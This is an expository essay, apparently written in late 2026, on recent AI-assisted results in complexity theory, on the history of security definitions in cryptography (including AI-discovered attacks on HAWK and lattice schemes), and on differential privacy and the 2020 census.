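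In the graph we made from three clauses, the six points outside the independent set touch all 15 lines, because no line joins two points inside the set. Finding the smallest group of points that touches every line is NP-hard, but we can easily find a group at most twice that size. We pick any line that no chosen point touches, choose both its ends, and repeat. The smallest group must contain at least one end of each line we picked, so ours is at most twice as large. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that if the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a group at most 1.99 times the smallest size unless P = NP. Now that the conjecture has been proved, this and many similar results depend only on P ≠ NP.

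OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with a computer-checked version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours in September. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She also found, he writes, that it proves the main applications without relying on the conjecture.

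### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false. People had long known faster methods than trying them all. John D. Cook, a consultant, cites a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps (*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some inputs.

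OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own. As Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is roughly

2^(K · n · log log n / √log n),

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c the exponent eventually falls below cn. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, and it reaches 0.1 only when n is about 2^20,000.

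The algorithm is useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the version achieving this bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers this kind of threshold but estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

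People understood this proof much faster than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simplified versions within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions in their proof were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

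### After the refutation

Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of published results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their proofs are still correct, but a theorem that relies on a false assumption does not establish its conclusion, so researchers have had to re-examine each one.

Some of the conclusions are false, including that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, and as we saw, this is the same problem with lines and gaps swapped. Another case is Cluster Editing, where we want to change at most k friendships so that people fall into separate groups of mutual friends. Cao and Chen had conjectured that its running time grows subexponentially with k, and others had refuted this by assuming the hypothesis.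 *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves that Cao and Chen were right. This did not follow from the new 3-SAT algorithm alone and needed a better reduction.

Nobody knows whether the new algorithm helps with other problems. If the chosen points also have to form a connected network, for example, the natural way to express this as a formula uses about n log n variables instead of n. That increases the exponent by a factor of about log n, while the algorithm reduces it by a factor of only about √log n, so there is no net speedup. Fortnow notes that, for a similar reason, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

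The third option is to rebuild a result on a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 hypothesis and shows that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε greater than 0. The new algorithm does not contradict this, because its exponent is larger than n^0.99 for large n. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of some other problem of size s². An algorithm that solved instances of size N in 2^(N^0.49) steps would then solve 3-SAT in 2^(s^0.98), which the hypothesis rules out. Arguments like this repair many old results, but with slightly weaker conclusions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) starts instead from the assumption that the difficulty of finding k mutual friends among n people can't be confined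 to a factor that depends only on k.

Gasarch's reaction in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes he wrote two years earlier on why he believed these assumptions. He thought the case for P ≠ NP was stronger than the case for the others, because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would make every problem in NP easy. A fast algorithm for 3SUM would have no comparable effect, since 3SUM had only 15 to 20 equivalent problems. He now suggests conjecturing that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm. The old exponents came from the best algorithms people had found, and I don't see much more reason to trust the new one.

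### Proving that something is hard

In November AI systems also proved two lower bounds that people had thought were far out of reach. One concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their signs. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that we can compute a determinant in polynomial time, while the best known method for the permanent of an n × n table takes about 2ⁿ steps. If the entries record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do. Counting these assignments seems hard, even though finding one is easy.

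In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that we can't compute the permanent with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VP is roughly the set of polynomials that we can compute this way, and VNP is a larger set for which the permanent is complete, so the conjecture is VP ≠ VNP. For more than forty years nobody could show that the permanent takes more than about n² log n operations, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive c. Any power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

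In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson notes that both proofs end with a diagonalization, which should be how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. But they don't settle P versus NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that arithmetic circuits, which can only add and multiply, may be much weaker than ordinary logical circuits. For example, we can test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero by trying random numbers, while the corresponding question for logical circuits is NP-complete.

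The other result is about multiplying two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices are 2 × 2 arrangements of smaller ones, so repeating the trick lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's October release reached an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November the company released a proof that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The new lower bound is still only n^2.25, on a problem in P, whereas proving P ≠ NP requires a bound that grows faster than every power of n.

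### P versus NP in December 2026

As of 3 December, P versus NP is open. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He argues that a proof would have to cover every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody has a good approach. A reader called Patrick replied that people could once have said the same about finding the densest way to pack spheres, a problem mathematicians eventually solved even though it also required ruling out infinitely many arrangements. I think Patrick is right that having to rule out infinitely many cases isn't enough to justify Fortnow's confidence, though the barriers are a better reason for it.

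Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. On 25 November he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Forecasts in this area have a poor record. In January 2026, for example, Gasarch expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years.

### Hard problems that people solve every day

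P versus NP concerns worst-case running time on sufficiently large inputs. An algorithm counts as slow if it is slow on some inputs of each large size, however rare those inputs are. In practice, engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables. Their programs set variables one at a time and follow the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the combination of choices that caused it. The method can take exponential time, but formulas from real designs usually have enough structure to make it fast. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat this method.

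An answer either way might change little in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could be true while our programs handle nearly every case we care about. Fortnow says we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, for which we would need P = NP.

Gödel wanted to know whether machines could take over the search for proofs. A practical proof of P = NP would have guaranteed that they could for every theorem with a reasonably short proof. AI systems now find proofs of famous conjectures without that guarantee. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems people gave it for the October release, as Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026). Mathematicians can tolerate that success rate because the failures do no harm, but an attacker who can read one message in ten has broken a code. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances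 are hard, and a code needs nearly all of them to be hard.

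## Security definitions in cryptography

For most of its history, cryptography had no definition of a secure cipher. People designed ciphers, others broke them, and the designers tried again. Barak and colleagues describe this as a game of "cat and mouse". In the 1840s Edgar Allan Poe concluded that people could solve any cipher that people could invent. Shannon gave the first exact definition of secrecy in 1949 and used it to prove that, contrary to Poe's conclusion, an unbreakable cipher is possible.

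### Perfect secrecy

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 70% chance that a general's next message is an order to advance. A cipher has perfect secrecy if 70% is still the right estimate after she intercepts the encrypted message, or ciphertext. For every message m and ciphertext c,

Pr(m | c) = Pr(m),

where the left side is the probability of m for someone who has seen c. Iwamoto, Ohta and Shikata (2014), in *Security Formalizations and Their Relationships for Encryption and Key Agreement*, write the same condition as I(M; C) = 0. This is the mutual information from Shannon's definition of capacity. An engineer wants it to be as large as possible for the receiver, and a cryptographer wants it to be zero for the attacker.

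A cipher called the one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a random string of binary digits, the key, and the sender adds it to the message digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. An attacker who sees 1101 can't rule out any message, since 0000 would have produced it with the key 1101, and 1111 with the key 0010. All 16 keys are equally likely, so each of the 16 messages is as likely as it was before the attacker saw the ciphertext.

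Shannon proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. For any given ciphertext, every possible message must encrypt to it under some key, or an attacker could rule that message out. No two messages can encrypt to it under the same key, or the receiver couldn't tell which one was sent, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. People also can't use a key twice, because adding two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

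Ordinary ciphers use a short key, of perhaps 128 bits, for messages of any length. An attacker with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and see which one gives readable text. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Shannon's theorem still applies to this attacker, because his definition puts no limit on how much an attacker can compute.

### Public keys without a definition

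In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a way for two people who have never met to communicate secretly. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second, secret key for decrypting those messages. This scheme can't meet Shannon's definition of security, perfect secrecy, because an attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message with the published key until one matched the ciphertext. For several years nobody had a definition to replace Shannon's.

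Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the best-known scheme, RSA, in 1977. The published key consists of a product N of two large primes and an exponent e. To encrypt a number m, we divide mᵉ by N and keep the remainder. With N = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. The receiver, who knows that 33 = 3 × 11, can work out that dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. People called such a scheme secure if nobody but the receiver could efficiently recover a message from its encryption.

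That isn't enough if the message is either "buy" or "sell", since an attacker can encrypt both words herself and see which result matches. A subtler problem appeared in a method for playing poker by telephone, which the inventors of RSA described in 1979. It represented cards as numbers and encrypted them in a way related to RSA. Richard Lipton noticed that this encryption preserves whether a number is a square modulo the prime p that the players use. For example, the squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, the only nonzero remainders when a square is divided by 7. If the aces happen to be squares and most other cards are not, a player can spot likely aces without decrypting anything.

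### The indistinguishability game

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, started from the poker problem. Their 1982 paper, published in full in 1984, introduced semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if having the ciphertext barely improves an efficient attacker's ability to compute anything about the message. "Efficient" means polynomial time, as in P versus NP, and the attacker may make random choices. The definition relaxes Shannon's by covering only efficient attackers and allowing them a tiny advantage.

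"Anything" covers every possible fact about every possible message, so this is hard to check directly. Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent game:

1. The attacker receives the public key and chooses two messages of the same length.
2. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and gives her the ciphertext.
3. She guesses which message it contains.

An attacker who guesses at random which of the two messages was encrypted is right half of the time. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better, meaning that any advantage over 1/2 shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1/n to any other fixed power as the key length n grows. The two messages must have the same length because encryption does not hide length, and an attacker could otherwise tell an encrypted film from an encrypted word by its size.

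The game covers every fact about a message. If an attacker could tell from a ciphertext whether the message contains a price, she could win by choosing one message that does and one that doesn't. Because the attacker chooses the messages, the definition also doesn't depend on what people will send, much as Shannon's telephone line had to work for any conversation.

The attacker always wins this game against RSA in its basic form, and against every other public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message the same way. She encrypts her first message with the public key and checks whether the result matches the ciphertext she received, which reveals which message was encrypted. A secure scheme therefore has to randomize encryption so that each message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts.

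Goldwasser and Micali built one that encrypts a single binary digit at a time. The public key is again a product N of two primes, together with a number y that is not a square modulo either of them. To send 0, we pick a random number and send its square modulo N. To send 1, we also multiply the square by y. With N = 77 and y = 6, the numbers 4, 9 and 23 are all encryptions of 0, and 24 and 54 are encryptions of 1. The receiver knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and looks at the remainder after dividing by 7. For 23 the remainder is 2, which is a square modulo 7, so the digit is 0. For 24 the remainder is 3, which is not a square modulo 7, so the digit is 1. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the factors of N.

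### What a security proof establishes

Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme is secure under the hardness assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the squares modulo N from the other numbers the scheme produces. The proof is a reduction, like those that connect NP-complete problems. Suppose an attacker wins the game for one-bit messages 60% of the time. To find out whether a number z is a square, we multiply it by a random square, which doesn't change the answer, and give her the result as a ciphertext. If z is a square, this is a proper encryption of 0, and otherwise it is a proper encryption of 1. Her guess about the message is therefore also a guess about z, and it is right 60% of the time. We can repeat this with new random squares and take a majority vote until we are almost certain.

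The proof gives a weaker guarantee for longer messages. We can change the first message into the second, one digit at a time, to form a chain of messages. If the attacker can tell the two ends of the chain apart, she must be able to tell some pair of neighbours apart, but for messages of 1,000 digits, her advantage on that pair may be only a thousandth as large. The theorem still holds, because a thousandth of a noticeable advantage is still noticeable under the asymptotic definition, but the loss can matter for a key of a particular size.

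So the proof shows that anyone who breaks the scheme can also solve a problem about numbers that mathematicians had studied since Gauss without reference to ciphers. The scheme is secure on the assumption that this problem is hard, and cryptographers can test that one assumption instead of every scheme that depends on it. Proving the assumption is out of reach, since it would imply P ≠ NP and more.

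### Attackers who can ask for decryptions

In the game above, the attacker can only encrypt messages. Moni Naor and Moti Yung in 1990, and Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon in 1991, studied stronger attackers who can also have ciphertexts decrypted. In Rackoff and Simon's version, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one she has to identify, both before and after she receives it.

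An attacker can win the new game against Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. If she receives 24, she multiplies it by the square 4 and gets 96, or 19 modulo 77. This is a different ciphertext for the same digit, so she may ask for its decryption, which also gives her the answer to her challenge. Pavlovic (2014), in *Chasing diagrams in cryptography*, points out how demanding the stronger definition is. If an attacker flips a single digit of an encrypted video, decrypting the altered version must not reveal even one digit of the original.

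In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were already giving real attackers a small part of the power to have almost anything decrypted. The industry standard for RSA encryption required every message to begin with a fixed pattern, and many servers returned a particular error when a decrypted message didn't fit it. RSA also lets an attacker multiply a hidden message by a number of her choice. In our small example, multiplying the ciphertext 31 by 2³ gives 17 modulo 33, which decrypts to 8, twice the original message. Bleichenbacher's attacker sends the server many ciphertexts altered in this way. Whenever the server accepts one, she learns that the multiplied message lies in a small range, which narrows down the original. After about a million attempts she has the whole message, which in practice was the key to someone's secure web session.

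The stronger definition had existed for seven years by then. That same year, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup presented a practical scheme that met it, and the next version of the RSA standard included a better method. But many companies kept the old method and tried to hide the error messages. In 2017 researchers found variants of the attack that worked against servers on 27 of the 100 most visited web domains.

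Different kinds of attacker require different security definitions. Andrew Yao studied computations on several people's secret inputs, such as an auction in which each bidder learns only whether she won. His protocol assumed that participants follow the rules and only try to learn extra information from the messages. Barak and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and describe how Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson removed it by making each participant prove at every step that she has followed the rules, without revealing her secrets. This method converts any protocol that is secure against participants who follow the rules into one that is secure against participants who cheat.

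Schemes that pass the game individually can also become insecure when combined with other programs. Suppose we change a cipher that passes the game so that it outputs its key whenever that key is the message to be encrypted. It still passes, because an attacker would have to guess the key to exploit the change. But a backup program that encrypts everything on the computer, including the key, would expose the key. Ran Canetti, Ueli Maurer and others responded with definitions that compare a real system with an ideal one, such as a channel that reveals only the length of each message. Iwamoto and colleagues give a version in which a protocol is secure with error ε if no test can distinguish the two systems by more than ε, once a simulator has supplied the ideal system with imitation ciphertexts. If we build a second protocol, with error δ, on top of the first, the total error is at most ε +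 δ.

Even these definitions usually describe an algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how long it takes. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) reports three rounds of emergency patches to the reference software for ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard, because the software's running time could reveal secrets. Cryptographers usually classify these as attacks on the software and not on ML-KEM, but the distinction may not matter to someone whose messages leak. Here too, people have extended the definition. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a policy that treats every branch a program takes and every memory address it uses as visible to the attacker, and requires that none of these depend on secrets. Programmers can check this property with proof-checking software like Lean.

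### A definition that nobody can meet

Each of these revisions gave the attacker more power, but program obfuscation needed a weaker definition of security. Obfuscation aims to rewrite a program so that people can run it but not understand it. Diffie and Hellman suggested in 1976 that this could turn an ordinary cipher into public-key encryption. You would build your secret key into the encryption program, obfuscate the program and publish it.

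In 2001 Boaz Barak, Goldreich and five co-authors studied the natural definition of obfuscation, which they called a virtual black box. It requires that anything someone can efficiently compute from the text of the obfuscated program, they could also compute by giving inputs to a sealed copy and seeing the outputs. They proved that some programs can't be obfuscated in this sense by any method.

Their argument, like Turing's, uses a program that takes another program as input. Let a and b be two random 100-digit numbers. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 if it isn't. Someone with sealed copies of both will see only zeros unless she guesses one of the secret numbers, so she can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. If she has an obfuscated version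 of C instead, she can give its text to D. The obfuscated version still outputs b on input a, so D outputs 1, whereas D outputs 0 for the program that always outputs 0. She can therefore use the text to tell the two programs apart, which she couldn't do with the sealed copies. Barak and his co-authors then combined C and D into a single program that nobody can obfuscate.

The same paper proposed a weaker definition. An indistinguishability obfuscator takes two programs of the same size that compute the same function and produces versions that no efficient attacker can tell apart. The definition doesn't mention any secret, but Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that such an obfuscator hides as much as any obfuscation of a given size can. Let P be a program and Q the best possible obfuscation of it. P and Q compute the same function, so once we pad P to the length of Q, an efficient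 attacker can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. Anything she can learn from the obfuscated P she could also learn from the obfuscated Q, which she could make herself from Q. So the obfuscated P reveals nothing that Q wouldn't.

Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate obfuscator in 2013. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters soon used the weaker definition and a specially designed cipher to carry out Diffie and Hellman's idea. Other researchers broke several early candidates. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. It is far too slow to use. Still, the impossibility proof had shown researchers which definition to abandon, and the replacement gave them a problem to work on for nearly twenty years.

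### The dispute over provable security

By the 2000s, many cryptographers expected a new scheme to come with a proof of security. In "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", posted in 2004, Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes objected to how people used these proofs. They thought the phrase "provable security" misled people outside the field, who might believe that a scheme with a proof was certain to be safe.

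One of their examples was the better method in the revised RSA standard. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published the method with a security proof in 1994. People relied on the proof for years before Shoup found in 2001 that it did not establish security against the strongest attackers. Other researchers soon repaired the proof for RSA, but with a larger loss in the reduction.

Koblitz and Menezes also complained about such losses. Suppose a theorem turns an attack that takes 2⁸⁰ steps into a solution of some hard problem in 2¹³⁰ steps. If the best known algorithm for that problem takes 2¹¹² steps, the attack wouldn't contradict anything we believe, so the theorem gives no assurance at that key size. People can choose larger keys to compensate, but they often cite the theorem and keep the small keys.

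Many proofs also treat a hash function, which turns a file into a short string, as if its outputs were random. In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure under this idealization and insecure with every actual hash function. Those schemes are artificial, and nobody has found a similar failure in a scheme designed for use.

Goldreich replied in 2006 with "On Post-Modern Cryptography", where he wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer. He accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding the purpose of theoretical research. The main argument for his side is that nobody can test security by experiment. We can try the attacks we know, but a real attacker will look for others, so we can reasonably make assumptions about her computing power but not about her strategy. Only a proof can cover every strategy at once. Errors in proofs and careless readings of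 them are reasons to do the work better.

Pavlovic partly agrees with both sides. He thinks formalization has consolidated the field, but that definitions have become so long that experts may check complicated proofs less carefully and miss errors. Machine checking would help with errors, but not with loose reductions. PQShield (2026) accepts a loose reduction in its report on ML-KEM. The proof against quantum attackers is looser than the ordinary proof, but PQShield considers it sufficient. The estimates of how much security each key size provides are based on the computing resources that the best known attacks need, which is close to the practice Koblitz and Menezes described.

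Both sides wanted to keep the definitions. Rogaway had argued in 2004 that definitions changed cryptography more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did, and that they can be useful even without theorems. Bleichenbacher's attack supports the second claim, because a company that had compared its servers with the 1991 game could have noticed, without proving anything, that an error message partly answers a decryption request.

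### The findings of 2026

AI systems have recently become good at attacking schemes and assumptions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing post-quantum schemes, which should stay secure even against the large quantum computers that would break RSA. One candidate was HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signature security is defined by another game, in which the attacker can get signatures on any messages it chooses and must then forge one on a new message.

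*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, which had withstood two years of expert review. The estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. The model also made the best known attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so it poses no practical threat. Cryptographers study weakened ciphers to estimate the full cipher's security margin.

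A larger result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic released four papers by an internal version of Claude. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to solve a large system of linear equations when every right-hand side contains a small random error. The method taught in school fails here because it makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. To keep keys short, the standards use equations with extra algebraic structure, and one of the four papers gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

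The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, had seen the work in advance. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps for a fixed number of structured components of size n. This grows much more slowly than an exponential, but the notation leaves out a constant in the exponent. In the standards n is 256, so n^(log n) would be 2⁶⁴ steps, while n^(16 log n), which the same notation allows, would be 2¹⁰²⁴. The panel estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It also notes that the speedup comes from increasing n, whereas the standards reach higher security by adding components and keeping n at 256. The panel expects people to improve the attack but can't say whether the improvements will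 ever reach practical sizes. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Other findings remain secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some current systems. A joint statement with two other government offices said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at both companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding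 their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027.

### What had to change

None of the published results has forced anyone to revise a definition. HAWK turned out to be weaker than its designers thought, and the lattice problems behind the standards turned out to be easier for large n, but the games that define secure encryption and secure signatures haven't changed. The undisclosed findings probably fit this pattern too, since the companies say they lie in the mathematics. The definitions already cover every efficient attacker, whether a person or an AI system designed the attack. By contrast, Bleichenbacher's attacker did something the original game didn't allow, which was enough to prompt a new definition without any advance in mathematics.

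Security is hard to define for a single fixed hash function. Cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find a collision, which is two files with the same hash. But there are more files than hashes, so collisions exist, and so does a very short program that prints one, though nobody knows which program it is. The statement "no efficient program finds a collision" is therefore false, and people rely instead on nobody knowing how to find one. To address this, Rogaway proposed in "Formalizing Human Ignorance" (2006) that theorems should give an explicit way to turn any attack on a scheme into a collision. Such a theorem would still be correct if the attacker were an AI system, but security would then depend on AI systems, as well as people, not knowing how to find a collision.

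Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes the new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that confidence should come from whether systems withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries. Stable definitions make adapting easier. If the security proof for a messaging protocol assumes only that no efficient attacker can beat its encryption scheme in a particular game, engineers can replace the scheme with any other that has this property, and the proof still applies. CIRG recommends designing systems for such replacements and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. Such combinations are already common. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older scheme.

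## Privacy and fairness

Agencies that publish statistics want strangers to learn from their data without learning about the people in it. This aim is less clear-cut than that of a cipher, which should reveal a message to its recipient and nothing to anyone else. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined five years later, is almost the same requirement for ciphers. Ciphers can achieve semantic security, but Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet Dalenius's requirement.

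### Why Dalenius's goal is impossible

In Dwork's example, the exact height of the radio host Terry Gross is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. They would have learned very little from the remark alone. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, so she can't protect herself by staying out of it.

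Leaving out the Lithuanian average wouldn't solve the problem, because Dwork's proof covers every database from which people can learn answers they couldn't have predicted. Suppose an informant has seen the data and knows a secret about Gross. He turns the database's answers into a string of random-looking digits, uses the string as a one-time pad to encrypt the secret, and publishes the ciphertext. Anyone who can get those answers from the database can work out the pad and read the secret, but nobody else can. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this if they stay accurate enough to be useful, because the informant can allow for small errors.

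The argument doesn't work against ciphers, because the recipient of a message has a key that the attacker lacks. A database, by contrast, gives its users and its attackers the same answers.

A real informant is unlikely to go to this trouble, but ordinary research can have a similar effect. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never took part. By Dalenius's standard this is a breach of privacy, even though the purpose of the study was to learn about smokers in general.

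### Differential privacy

Dwork and Frank McSherry's replacement, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect what an agency publishes. Exact answers can reveal a single person's data. If a hospital reports that 41 of its staff have diabetes, and that 40 of the staff other than the director do, anyone who sees both counts can infer that the director has diabetes.

Let K be a procedure that takes a database and publishes something, with some randomness. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

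Pr(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(K(D₂) ∈ S).

If ε is 0, the output can't depend on the data. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing Gross's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, including an insurer reading the results and refusing to cover her. The insurer may still refuse because of what it learns about people like her, but her own participation will have changed the chance of that only slightly.

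To publish a count this way, we add random noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so it is enough to draw the noise x from a distribution with density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). When ε is 1, the density falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each unit away from zero.

Suppose the hospital publishes 43 as its noisy count of staff with diabetes. This is 2 away from 41, the true count if the director has diabetes, and 3 away from 40, the true count if she doesn't. The output 43 is therefore 2.7 times as likely if she has diabetes, and no output can differ in likelihood between the two cases by a larger factor. An attacker who knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 50% chance that the director has diabetes will end up with an estimate between 27% and 73%, whatever number the hospital publishes.

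The published count is within 1 of the true count 63% of the time and within 3 of it 95% of the time. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so an error of 3 would make a count of 4 useless but hardly matter for a count of 40,000.

Someone who could ask the same question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and almost certainly recover the exact count. The definition accounts for this because the ε values of separate answers add up, a property called composition. A hundred answers with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 100, which permits a factor of e¹⁰⁰, too large to protect anyone. To keep the total at 1, each answer must have an ε of 0.01, which makes the noise 100 times as large. Dwork showed that this accounting still works when people choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

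Some sets of questions need less noise than this. If we sort people into categories and publish how many are in each, adding one person changes only one count, so we can publish the whole table with no more noise in each count than it would need if published alone.

### The 2020 census

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households in other places. The Bureau was more likely to swap households that would be easy to identify, but it kept the exact rules and the number of swaps secret. The Census Bureau (2021) concluded that modern computers had made swapping ineffective against attempts to reidentify people. It adopted a method based on differential privacy for the 2020 census and published the code.

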